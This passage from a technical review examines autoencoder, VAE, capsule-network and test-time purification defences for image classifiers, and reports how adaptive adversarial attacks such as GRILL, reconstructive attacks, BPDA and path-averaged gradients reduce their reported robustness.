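Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues later ran such an attack with GRILL, their method for making up for the gradients that nearly flat layers erase. Let $\delta_{\text{out}}$ be the distance between the outputs for the clean and the attacked image, and $\delta_k$ the corresponding distance after layer $k$. GRILL maximises the product

$$\delta_{\text{out}}\sum_k\delta_k ,$$

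whose gradient is

$$\Big(\sum_k\delta_k\Big)\nabla\delta_{\text{out}}+\delta_{\text{out}}\sum_k\nabla\delta_k .$$

If the gradient of the output distance vanishes, the layers nearer the input still give the attack a direction. Multiplying by $\delta_{\text{out}}$ scales the steps from those layers, so the output still affects the attack. In an ablation, simply adding up the layer distances gave weaker attacks on both models tested.

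The effect was largest for NVAE, which has nearly flat directions in many of its layers. GRILL distorted NVAE's reconstructions 38% to 57% more than standard attacks did with the same L-infinity budget. For a single-layer VAE with the total-correlation penalty, the gain was at most 13%, and for the $\beta$-VAE it was about zero. These attacks used one perturbation for all images, which is harder than designing one for each image.

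Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues then added the HMC defence and optimised their attacks through it. GRILL caused up to 102% more distortion than the strongest standard attack for NVAE, 78% more for the $\beta$-VAE and 35% more for the VAE with the total-correlation penalty. An evaluation using only the standard attack would have overestimated how well HMC protects these models. HMC still reduced the overall distortion, but the tests didn't include a classifier, so it is unclear how much protection remains.

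The results for NVAE also cast doubt on the case for several latent layers. Willetts and colleagues found that depth made VAEs harder to attack, and Kuzina and colleagues' bound favours flexible encoders such as deep ones. But NVAE was the deepest VAE in the later tests, and standard attacks overstated its robustness the most. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues did not test the Seatbelt-VAE, so it is unclear whether any of its advantage came from poor gradients.

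### Keeping the outline and replacing the details

In a generator with several latent layers, some codes mostly control broad features, such as the shape of a face, and others control fine details. *Pre-trained Multiple Latent Variable Generative Models are good defenders against Adversarial Attacks* (Serez, Cristani and colleagues, 2024) uses this to purify images without training a purifier. Its generators are NVAE and StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network that it pairs with an existing encoder. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) had already used both as purifiers for comparison, but with NVAE it only encoded and decoded the attacked image.

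Serez and colleagues encode the image into codes $z_0^e,\dots,z_{N-1}^e$, ordered from coarse to fine, and draw a fresh set $z_i^s$ from the prior. They then mix the two,

$$z_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,z_i^e+\alpha_i\,z_i^s ,$$

and decode the result. A simple rule is $\alpha_i=(i+1)/N$. With NVAE's 24 codes, it keeps about 96% of the coarsest code and replaces the finest one completely. In practice they capped $\alpha_i$ at 0.7 for two of their three tasks, since higher values harmed clean accuracy too much. They also tried choosing the weights by an automatic search that measured accuracy on FGSM examples.

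The purified image can look quite different from the original. A car may change colour or stand in front of a new background, which doesn't matter if the classifier only has to name the type of car. Serez and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task difficult, because the attack has to change the coarse codes to affect the result, but the budget allows only small changes to the pixels.

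Latent-space attacks give reason to doubt the argument's assumption that small pixel changes have little effect on the coarse codes. The encoder computes every code from the same pixels, and nothing in its training prevents it from being sensitive to faint patterns. Kuzina and colleagues changed NVAE's reconstructions by attacking its higher-level latent variables.

Serez and colleagues' tests are more demanding than those of Defense-VAE. They used DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack against the purifier and classifier together, averaging the gradients over 32 random runs where their hardware allowed. The tasks were to classify faces as male or female, recognise 100 people, and distinguish four types of car, with 100 test images per task.

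ND-VAE, a VAE trained to turn attacked images into clean ones, much like Defense-VAE, generally did best on people and cars, and the pre-trained generators were competitive. So this approach can keep some advantage over other purifiers when the attack includes the purifier, at least in a comparison on 100 images. On male and female faces, an adversarially trained classifier was clearly strongest under these two attacks but failed under AutoAttack, so the ranking on that task evidently depended on the attack.

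### Smoothing, blur and noise

A VAE could be robust because it has learned which changes to an image matter, or only because it blurs the image and adds noise. Either blur or noise can defeat an oblivious attack, even if the VAE has learned nothing about images.

Luo and Pfister (2018), in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, compared VAEs with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail by a fixed rule. They trained the VAEs on clean images only and assumed an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defence. Under their strongest FGSM attack on MNIST, accuracy was 84.5% with the VAE, 50.5% with JPEG and 40.8% without a defence. On larger photographs the VAE's advantage mostly disappeared. With the largest perturbations, accuracy was 54.8% with coarse JPEG compression and between 47.0% and 56.3% with VAEs applied to separate patches of the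 image. On CIFAR-10, coarse JPEG compression beat the VAE when perturbations were large, which Luo and Pfister suggested was because JPEG discards more information.

A simple filter shows why losing information helps and how an attacker can respond. Suppose an attack changes the pixels by $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ in a chequerboard pattern, and the defence replaces each pixel with the average over a 3 by 3 block. Each block contains five changes of one sign and four of the other, so a change of only $\varepsilon/9$ remains. An attacker who knows about the filter can instead use a smooth pattern, with the same sign over large areas, and almost all of it will pass through. The defence still helps if the classifier reacts less to smooth patterns, but measuring how much requires an attack computed through the filter.

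Luo and Pfister chose a VAE partly for its randomness. They describe defence as a game in which a player who always responds the same way gives the opponent a fixed target. They then lowered the weight of the divergence term to sharpen the reconstructions, but this also made the model less random, because that term causes both the blur and the noise.

Noise in training forces the decoder to give similar images for neighbouring codes, and this smoothness remains when the defender switches the noise off. But noise at test time may only disturb the attacker's search. In Serez and colleagues' tests on people and cars, adding Gaussian noise to the input improved the results against the Carlini–Wagner attack but made little difference against DeepFool. Their Carlini–Wagner attack used a confidence margin of only 0.01 to 0.05, so noise could probably undo it easily. If the noise had made the system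 more robust in general, it should also have helped against DeepFool.

There is little evidence that the variational part itself helps. Hlihor and colleagues found that a VAE had no obvious advantage over a plain autoencoder. Most of the other tests compare one VAE with another, or with a completely different defence, so they cannot separate the effect of variational training from that of compression. *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) makes the comparison more directly, with an autoencoder and a classifier trained together.

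## Capsule networks: checking a prediction by redrawing the input

Most of the autoencoders described so far reconstruct an image without using the classifier's answer. They can redraw an attacked 4 almost perfectly while the classifier labels it a 9, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal the attack. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) tied the reconstruction to the answer. Its network predicts a class, redraws the image from its representation of that class alone, and rejects the image if the redrawn version doesn't match. This check caught most standard attacks on simple images. Attacks designed to evade it often succeeded, but many of the attacked images also looked like the new class to people. Part of the protection probably came from uninformative gradients, and a later attack weakened it further.

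### Drawing from the predicted class alone

Frosst and colleagues used a capsule network, which groups its units into capsules that each output a vector instead of a single number. The final layer has one capsule per class. The length of each capsule's vector measures how strongly the network detects that class, and the direction describes properties such as the object's pose.

A decoder $r$ turns these vectors back into an image. In training it receives the vector for the correct class, with all the others set to zero, and learns to reproduce the input. At test time it receives the vector for the predicted class $f(x)$, and the system rejects the image if

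$$\lVert r(v_{f(x)})-x\rVert_2>\theta .$$

In one example, Frosst and colleagues altered images of a 6 and a 9 so that the network predicted a 1. The images redrawn from the capsule for 1 looked more like a 1 than the inputs did, which made the mismatch between input and redrawing easy to detect.

An ordinary reconstruction error roughly measures the distance from an image to the nearest natural image of any kind, while the class-conditional error measures the distance to the nearest image of the predicted class. The class-conditional check can therefore detect an adversarial example even if it lies on the data manifold, as long as it is far from the predicted class's part of the manifold.

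*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) shows the difficulty of detecting attacks without using the classifier's prediction. Its decoder redraws the image from the classifier's internal features, regardless of the class the classifier chooses. The researchers found that no fixed threshold on the reconstruction error cleanly separated normal images from attacked ones, especially when the attack was weak, and they trained another autoencoder to recognise the pattern of the errors.

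If the decoder could draw only members of class $t$ from the capsule for $t$, an attacked image would pass as $t$ only if it came within $\theta$ of such a member, so the attacker would have to make the image look like the class they wanted. This reasoning fails if the decoder can draw other things from that capsule, or if $\theta$ is so large that images of different classes lie within $\theta$ of each other. Blurry drawings require a large $\theta$, because clean images must pass too.

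### Attacking the prediction and the drawing together

*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) compared a capsule network with two ordinary convolutional networks that had the same number of parameters. One convolutional network divides its last hidden layer into groups of units, one per class, and gives the decoder only the predicted class's group. The other gives the decoder the entire layer. All three networks had similar accuracy on clean images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN.

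They set $\theta$ to reject 5% of clean images, ten times the rate of MagNet's reconstruction-error detector on CIFAR-10. They then measured the undetected rate, the share of all attacked images that both fool the classifier and pass the check. The L-infinity budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets. The 0.1 budget is about 25/255, three times the usual budget for small colour photographs.

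On MNIST, the capsule network detected every successful PGD attack. It also rejected many images that were corrupted without an attack. For example, artificial fog made it misclassify 83.7% of the digits, but it rejected all the images it misclassified.

PGD in this form targets only the classifier. For a fairer test, Qin and colleagues wrote a "reconstructive attack" with two updates per step:

$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta+c\,\beta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta,y)\big),$$

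$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta-c\,(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\lVert r(v_{f(x+\delta)})-(x+\delta)\rVert_2\big).$$

The upper update pushes the image away from its true class $y$, and the lower one makes the image easier to redraw from whichever class the network now predicts. The step size is $c$, and Qin and colleagues tuned the balance $\beta$ for each network and dataset to make the attack as strong as possible. In a targeted version, the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and lowers the error for that class's capsule.

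The untargeted attack may be weaker than it could be. Until the prediction changes, the lower update makes the image easier to redraw as its true class, which works against the upper update.

| Dataset | Attack | Capsule network | Convolutional, predicted class only | Convolutional, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, targeted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 2% | 8% | 47% |
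| MNIST | Reconstructive, targeted | 33.7% | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| MNIST | Reconstructive, untargeted | 37.9% | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, targeted | 10% | 28% | 19% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 26% | 37% | 81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Reconstructive, targeted | 29.8% | 72.0% or 84.4% | 88.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Reconstructive, untargeted | 75.5% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | PGD, targeted | 46% | 90% | 86% |
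| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| SVHN | Reconstructive, targeted | 79.2% | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | Reconstructive, untargeted | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The table gives undetected rates, so lower is better. The paper reports two different figures for one of the Fashion-MNIST tests.

The capsule network had the lowest undetected rate in most tests. One exception was untargeted PGD on Fashion-MNIST, where its rate was 51%, compared with 24% and 34% for the convolutional networks. An attacker who knew about the check and would accept any wrong class succeeded against the capsule network on 37.9% of MNIST images and almost all SVHN images. Qin and colleagues partly blame pixel distance, a poor measure of visual similarity in colour photographs.

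Giving the decoder only the predicted class usually helped the convolutional network, most clearly against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it hurt under the untargeted reconstructive attack on MNIST. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, a capsule network detected more attacks when its decoder received only the predicted class's capsule than when it received every capsule. Conditioning on the class therefore seems useful, but it doesn't explain the capsule network's whole advantage, because the capsule network often did much better than the convolutional network with the same kind of decoder.

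### When the attacked image really changes class

The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST is large because an attacker with a free choice of class can pick one that already looks similar to the input. In the first version of the paper, Qin and colleagues showed which classes the reconstructive attack could turn into which others. An ankle boot could become only a sandal or a sneaker, while a shirt could become a T-shirt, a pullover, a dress or a coat. The convolutional networks didn't show this pattern, so an attacker could more easily make them assign an image to an unrelated class.

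Many of the attacked images also came to resemble the target class. Frosst and colleagues had noticed that SVHN digits attacked towards 0 often looked like a 0, but the allowed change grew with each step, so 100 steps of 0.01 could in principle have changed a pixel completely. Qin and colleagues limited the change to 25/255 and found the same resemblance in a random sample of attacks that had fooled the capsule network and escaped detection. They rarely saw it with the convolutional networks. They also noted that some of the capsule network's images were still ordinary adversarial examples.

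If an image is altered to make the network answer 0, and people also see a 0 in it, it is no longer an adversarial example. The network's answer is correct, so rejecting the image would be a mistake. The undetected rate still counts the image as a failure, because the test assumes that a small change never alters the true class. A high undetected rate could therefore exaggerate the weakness of the defence, and the only way to measure by how much is to have people judge the images.

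### Deflecting attacks and asking people

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, made this effect a goal. They call an attack "deflected" if the image it produces looks like the target class.

In their earlier design, the decoder could draw the wrong class from a capsule. For example, the network labelled an attacked 4 as a 3, but labelled its own drawing from the capsule for 3 as a 4. They therefore added a loss that trains the network to give the drawing the same class as the input. At test time, an image must pass three checks: the reconstruction error must be below the threshold, the predicted class's drawing must be closer to the input than any other class's drawing, and the network must give that drawing the predicted class. The last check resembles MagNet's comparison of the classifier's answers before and after reconstruction.

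The adapted attack alternates ordinary PGD updates with updates that lower

$$\lVert r(v_k)-x'\rVert_2+20\,L\big(r(v_k),k\big),\qquad k=f(x').$$

Qin and colleagues left a term for the closest-drawing check out of their attack because including it made the attack weaker. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 5% of clean images rejected, the undetected rate was 28.9%. Two earlier detectors let through about 98% of the attacks designed for them.

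There are signs that gradient masking makes this result look stronger than it is. Plain PGD changed the label to the target on only 49.3% of CIFAR-10 images, although the network had no adversarial training. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on the perturbation, failed on 22% of images, while an attack based on L1 distance succeeded on all of them. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so some of its failures probably came from the attack's search rather than the network's robustness.

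Qin and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label 1,500 SVHN images. Five people saw each image, with no time limit. The images included clean digits, attacks that had fooled the new network and escaped detection, and PGD attacks that had fooled an ordinary convolutional network. The attack budget was 16/255. Among black-box attacks, which Qin and colleagues had made on a separately trained copy, people saw the target class in 69.7% of the images for the new network and 14.3% for the convolutional network.

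The difference is large, but the 69.7% probably overstates how often attacks are deflected. At most 37% of the black-box attacks fooled the new network, and the study used only those that also escaped detection. An image that really looks like a 3 should fool almost any network, while one that exploits a quirk of the copy often won't, so selecting the attacks that transferred favours images that have changed class. Consistent with this, people saw the target class less often in white-box attacks. It is also unclear whether the percentages include images that the five people labelled differently. If they don't, the true share is lower.

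The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues show one deflected image per class, chosen by hand and made with a perturbation budget of 25/255. They say that attacked images from this dataset don't reliably resemble the target class, though the objects in them are harder to identify than in clean photographs.

### Other comparisons with human judgement

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) independently tested whether redrawing brings a network closer to human perception. They started from noise and adjusted each image until two networks confidently disagreed, for example with one detecting a 7 and the other a 3. Thirty people then viewed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary MNIST images, and rated how likely each digit was to be present.

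Golan and colleagues redrew the image from each of the capsule network's ten capsules and used the ten reconstruction errors as class scores. These scores predicted people's ratings significantly better than the network's normal output did, which supports the idea that redrawing uses features people use. But a classifier built from one VAE per digit predicted the ratings better still, as did a simple method that compares an image's pixels with the training images of each class. That pixel method came last of seven on CIFAR-10, so the capsule network's success on digits may be weak evidence about photographs, where pixel distance is less meaningful.

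Attacks can also change the class people see in an image when the classifier has no capsules or decoder. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier adversarially on CIFAR-10 and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the classifier. The team counted an image as still valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, and for 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier.

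That is about 280 images, or 11% of those that fooled the classifier. So deflection does happen on photographs at a standard budget, but most of the successful attacks were adversarial examples in the usual sense. Leaving out the invalid images raised the classifier's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The study was small and the labellers knew the project, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### An attack that skips the routing

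In a capsule network, each lower-level capsule $i$ sends a vote $u_{j|i}$ to the capsule for class $j$. A procedure called routing repeatedly adjusts the weights $c_{ij}$ so that votes that agree count for more. The class vector is $g(\sum_i c_{ij}u_{j|i})$, where $g$ shrinks the vector's length to below 1. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that routing obscured the gradients. Their attack leaves it out and works on the plain average of the $N$ votes,

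$$g\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_{j|i}\Big).$$

The real network still uses routing when it classifies the finished image.

On CIFAR-10, PGD through the routing reduced a capsule network's accuracy to 17.3%, and PGD on the votes reduced it to 4.83%. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network fooled the capsule network 97.5% of the time, more often than PGD aimed at the capsule network itself, which also points to gradient masking. After adversarial training, the capsule network and an ordinary one were about equally robust, at 43.7% and 43.9%.

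Gu and colleagues then added their attack to the reconstructive attack of 2019. The undetected rate rose from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST, from 78.2% to 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN. On Fashion-MNIST, the capsule network now did slightly worse than a convolutional network that redraws the input from the predicted class (81.2% undetected). Gu and colleagues did not test the 2020 version with its three checks.

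Some of the undetected SVHN images again looked like the target class, even at a budget of 12/255, but others did not, particularly those with large digits or thin strokes. Gu and colleagues didn't ask people to label the images, so the share that were adversarial is unknown. Even if people saw the target class in 70% of the undetected SVHN images, about 29% of all attacked images would still be undetected adversarial examples.

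The reconstructive attack follows the decoder's gradient, which tends to draw features of the target class into the image. A different attack might find images that pass the check and still look like the original class, and a labelling study of images from the reconstructive attack cannot rule that out.

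## SOAP: lowering reconstruction error at test time

A defence can adjust an image that reconstructs badly until it reconstructs well, instead of rejecting it. Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, introduced SOAP, a broader version of this defence in which the task can be reconstruction or one of two others. In their tests, SOAP kept about 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than an adversarially trained network of the same size. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, reduced that accuracy to 3.7% with an attack that ran the adjustment at every step, which the original attacks had ignored.

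### A task that needs no labels

A defence can't lower the classification loss at test time because it doesn't know the true class. SOAP therefore trains the network on an additional self-supervised task, meaning one whose correct answer comes from the image itself. An encoder $f$ feeds both a classifier $g$ and a side network $h$, and training minimises

$$L_{\text{cls}}\big(g(f(x)),y\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{aux}}\big(h(f(x))\big).$$

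Shi and colleagues expected an attack that shifts the encoder's output towards a wrong class to harm the side task too. Undoing the harm to the side task should then also restore the class. At test time, SOAP keeps the network fixed and looks for a small change to the input $x'$ that lowers the side loss:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}} L_{\text{aux}}\big(h(f(x'+\delta))\big),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(\delta-\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{aux}}\big(h(f(x'+\delta))\big)\Big).$$

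This is PGD with the sign reversed and a different loss. The clipping keeps the change within the purification budget $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ and the pixels between 0 and 1. Purification with a VAE has the same form, but maximises the ELBO instead of minimising the side loss.

SOAP takes five steps, with $\gamma=0.1$ on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The defender doesn't know how large the attacker's perturbation is, so SOAP repeats the search with several values of $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ and keeps the smallest one that minimises the side loss.

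The side task depends on the dataset:

- On MNIST it is reconstruction. The side network is a decoder, and the loss is the squared reconstruction error. Training adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the digits.
- On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one version predicts whether the image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
- The other CIFAR version, label consistency, compares the classifier's logits for two altered copies of the image, for example one flipped and cropped. The loss is the squared distance between them.

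Shi and colleagues did not use reconstruction on CIFAR because autoencoders struggle with realistic images, so SOAP's CIFAR results test the search at test time but not reconstruction. Predicting rotation doesn't suit digits, since a 0 looks the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9.

### Why adjust the input instead of using the output?

The classifier in SOAP never sees the decoder's output. It classifies the adjusted input, which keeps details that the decoder would blur. The two-dimensional example of the leaky purifier shows another possible advantage. There the autoencoder was $R(x)=(x_1+ax_2,\,0)$, and its reconstruction error is

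$$\lVert x-R(x)\rVert^2=(1+a^2)\,x_2^2 .$$

The reconstruction error doesn't depend on $x_1$, so lowering it by gradient descent shrinks $x_2$ without changing $x_1$. If the descent converges, the result is the exact projection $(x_1,0)$, whatever the value of $a$. Even the overcorrecting autoencoder, whose output made the classifier easier to fool, works well as a purifier when the defence uses only its error.

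In the same example, the search can't undo an attack that moves the image along the first axis. Every point on that axis has zero reconstruction error, including those on the wrong side of the class boundary, so the search has no error to reduce.

### The original results

For the table, Shi and colleagues used a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The L-infinity budgets were the usual 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack had an L2 budget of 4 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10.

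| Dataset | Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 99.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training with PGD | 99.0% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| MNIST | Defense-GAN | 95.9% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | SOAP, reconstruction | 98.9% | 87.8% | 84.9% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 90.5% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training with PGD | 74.2% | 47.4% | 42.1% | 3.1% |
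| CIFAR-10 | PixelDefend | 79.0% | 39.9% | 29.9% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SOAP, rotation | 72.0% | 35.8% | 38.5% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SOAP, label consistency | 84.1% | 51.0% | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Most of the gain came from the search at test time. Without the search, accuracy under PGD was 27.5% for the reconstruction version on MNIST and 0.15% for the label consistency version on CIFAR-10.

These attacks were oblivious because they targeted the classifier and did not account for the purification, although Shi and colleagues call them white-box. With label consistency, 20 steps of PGD did no more damage than the single step of FGSM, which is a symptom of a poor attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack did even less damage, although its L2 budget was four times the usual one. It searches for the smallest change that crosses the class boundary, so a little purification may be enough to move the image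 back.

Shi and colleagues also tried an attack that took the side task into account. It maximised

$$L_{\text{cls}}-\beta L_{\text{aux}},$$

looking for an image that the classifier gets wrong but on which the side loss is already low, so that SOAP would leave it alone. Raising $\beta$ didn't reduce SOAP's accuracy, and for reconstruction and label consistency it increased it. They concluded that knowing the defence gave the attacker no straightforward advantage.

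But an attacker can succeed even if SOAP changes the image, as long as the purified image is misclassified. This attack never ran the purification, so it did not test for that.

### Attacking every image along the way

Croce and colleagues attacked the label-consistency version, which had done best on CIFAR-10. They first transferred FGSM examples from the classifier to the defended system and measured 54.5% accuracy. This was close to the 51.0% originally reported, so they were probably testing the same defence.

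Attackers usually get around a purifier like this by using BPDA with the identity, which leaves the purifier out of the gradient calculation. Differentiating through SOAP's loop would give almost the same gradient, because the derivative of the loop's sign function is zero almost everywhere. The exact gradient therefore treats SOAP's correction as a constant and contains no information about how the attacker's change will alter it.

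Croce and colleagues improved on this by using the images that SOAP produces along the way. If $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(T)}$ are the images after each purification step, the attack follows the average

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_u L_{\text{cls}}(u,y)\Big|_{u=x^{(t)}} .$$

This pushes the whole path towards misclassification instead of only its endpoint. They combined it with AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically, and ran it for 1,000 iterations. Accuracy fell to 3.7%, compared with 0.0% for the same network without purification. SOAP therefore added very little, and it made classifying an image 518 times slower.

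They did not test the rotation or reconstruction versions. The reconstruction version uses the same kind of loop, so it is open to the same attack, but its accuracy might fall less because MNIST is an easier dataset.

### Eight other defences that optimise at test time

SOAP was one of nine defences in the study. The table compares five of them on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The right column gives the same classifier's robust accuracy without the defence.

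| What the defence does at test time | Reported | Re-evaluated | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers SOAP's label-consistency loss | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Denoises with a learned gradient of the image density | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Makes the image look unattacked to a trained detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores similarity between altered copies of the image | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
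| Raises the classifier's confidence in its own answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |

Five of the nine defences started from a classifier that was already robust. None of them improved it, and four made it slightly worse.

The defence that raises the classifier's confidence couldn't have helped, because it doesn't change the classifier's answer. Any measured gain must therefore come from masked gradients. Croce and colleagues confirmed this with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. It reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence.

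Another of the nine defences applies SOAP's idea inside the network. It adds corrections to the classifier's intermediate outputs until principal component analysis or a small autoencoder reconstructs them well. Its inventors argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradients of the search for corrections were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues let the search finish and then computed gradients with the corrections held fixed. At a budget of only 2/255, this reduced the accuracy of their own copy of the defence from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

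Some of the original evaluations had also misused AutoAttack. By default, it returns the clean image when it fails to fool the model. Attacks on a robust classifier often fail, so when researchers transferred the output to the defended system, many of the "attacked" images were unmodified. One defence had 60.9% accuracy on AutoAttack's transferred output, but 52.2% when researchers instead transferred the images with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the original classifier.

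Croce and colleagues recommend this kind of transfer as a starting point for testing defences that optimise at test time. They then recommend using black-box attacks to check whether the defended system is more robust than the classifier alone. White-box attacks should go through the whole defence where possible. If the gradients fail, the tester should try several substitutes for the backward pass, including the average over intermediate images. Randomised defences need EOT or a fixed random seed. Finally, the tester should write an attack for the specific defence, which should do more damage than the standard attacks. If it does less, as in two of the papers Croce and colleagues examined, it needs more work.

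### Two earlier projections onto learned images

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested the argument that a search is too complicated to attack. They used PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, the two purifiers that Shi and colleagues later compared with SOAP.

PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, so it can assign a probability to a whole image. The defence searches pixel by pixel for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. Its inventors reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and dismissed attacks on the full system because the gradients would vanish and take too much computation. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, treating the defence as the identity function when computing gradients, and reduced accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness.

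Defense-GAN replaces the input with the closest image $G(z)$ that its generator can produce. The paper tests this defence with a Carlini–Wagner attack that tries to differentiate through the search. The attack fooled the weakest model on only 30% of images even with no limit on the perturbation, which is a sign of masked gradients.

Athalye and colleagues avoided the search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own images:

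$$\min_z\ \lVert G(z)-x\rVert_2^2+c\,L\big(G(z)\big),$$

where $L$ is a loss that rewards a wrong class. A perfect projection would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it. The attack succeeded on every MNIST digit, with an average L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier.

These images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its imperfect search moved them to slightly different images. BPDA with the identity worked better, reducing accuracy to 55% with L2 distances of up to about 4. Defense-GAN therefore kept more accuracy than PixelDefend, but partly because of its imperfect search, and a better search would have made it easier to attack.

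An image that reconstructs perfectly may still be misclassified, so the result for the perfect projection also matters for SOAP's reconstruction version. Shi and colleagues' table doesn't show this weakness because they attacked PixelDefend and Defense-GAN without the 2018 methods.

### Is a purifier safe if it can't be differentiated?

In August 2022, six months after Croce and colleagues' study, Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti presented a similar defence, APuDAE, in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*. It trains a denoising autoencoder, then lowers the autoencoder's reconstruction error by taking gradient steps on the input. Unlike SOAP, it uses reconstruction on photographs as well as digits.

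Against attacks on the classifier alone, adjusting the input worked much better than using the autoencoder's output. On CIFAR-10, classifying the output gave 79.0% accuracy on clean images and 36.7% under PGD without a random start. The best version of APuDAE, which adjusts the input, reached 90.8% and 72.9%. This version adds a little random noise at every step and stops adjusting an image when the reconstruction error falls to the average for clean images, which protects details that the autoencoder would otherwise treat as noise.

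Kalaria and colleagues gave another reason for adjusting the input. They considered the procedure non-differentiable, so that an attacker couldn't easily target the purifier and the classifier together. The basic procedure is in fact differentiable. Let $E(x)$ be the reconstruction error. One purification step and its derivative are

$$x^{+}=x-\alpha\nabla E(x),\qquad \frac{\partial x^{+}}{\partial x}=I-\alpha\nabla^2E(x).$$

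The second derivatives in $\nabla^2E$ exist almost everywhere for the kind of network that APuDAE uses, and standard software can compute the required products. Over 15 steps the attacker multiplies 15 such terms, which takes memory and time but needs only the chain rule. Croce and colleagues differentiated in the same way through a defence that takes a single gradient step on the input, and its accuracy fell from a reported 65.1% to 12.6%.

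In the two-dimensional example, each step multiplies $x_2$ by $1-2\alpha(1+a^2)$ and leaves $x_1$ unchanged. With $a=5$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the factor is 0.48, so almost nothing remains of $x_2$ after 15 steps. The full gradient of the score $x_1+10x_2$ is then nearly $(1,0)$, which is the right direction for the attacker. BPDA with the identity gives $(1,10)$. Under an L2 budget, this attack puts most of the perturbation into $x_2$, which the purifier removes, so it needs a budget of about 10 when 1 is enough. Under an L-infinity budget, the attack uses only the signs of the gradient, changes both values equally, and succeeds with a budget of 1. Whether an attack on a purifier succeeds can therefore depend on how the gradient is approximated and which distance limits the perturbation.

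Kalaria and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks of their own. One replaced the purification loop with a single pass through the autoencoder, and APuDAE kept 68.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other searched for images with a low reconstruction error, like Shi and colleagues' attack on the side task, and accuracy fell by 22 percentage points to 50.7%. These were first attempts at adaptive attacks, and neither ran the purification loop.

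The attacks may also have been weaker than described. As printed, the formula for the single-pass attack contains only the classifier. The formula for the other attack adds the reconstruction error to a quantity that the attack maximises, which would raise the error unless its weight were negative. If the experiments followed these formulas, the true accuracy could be much lower than reported.

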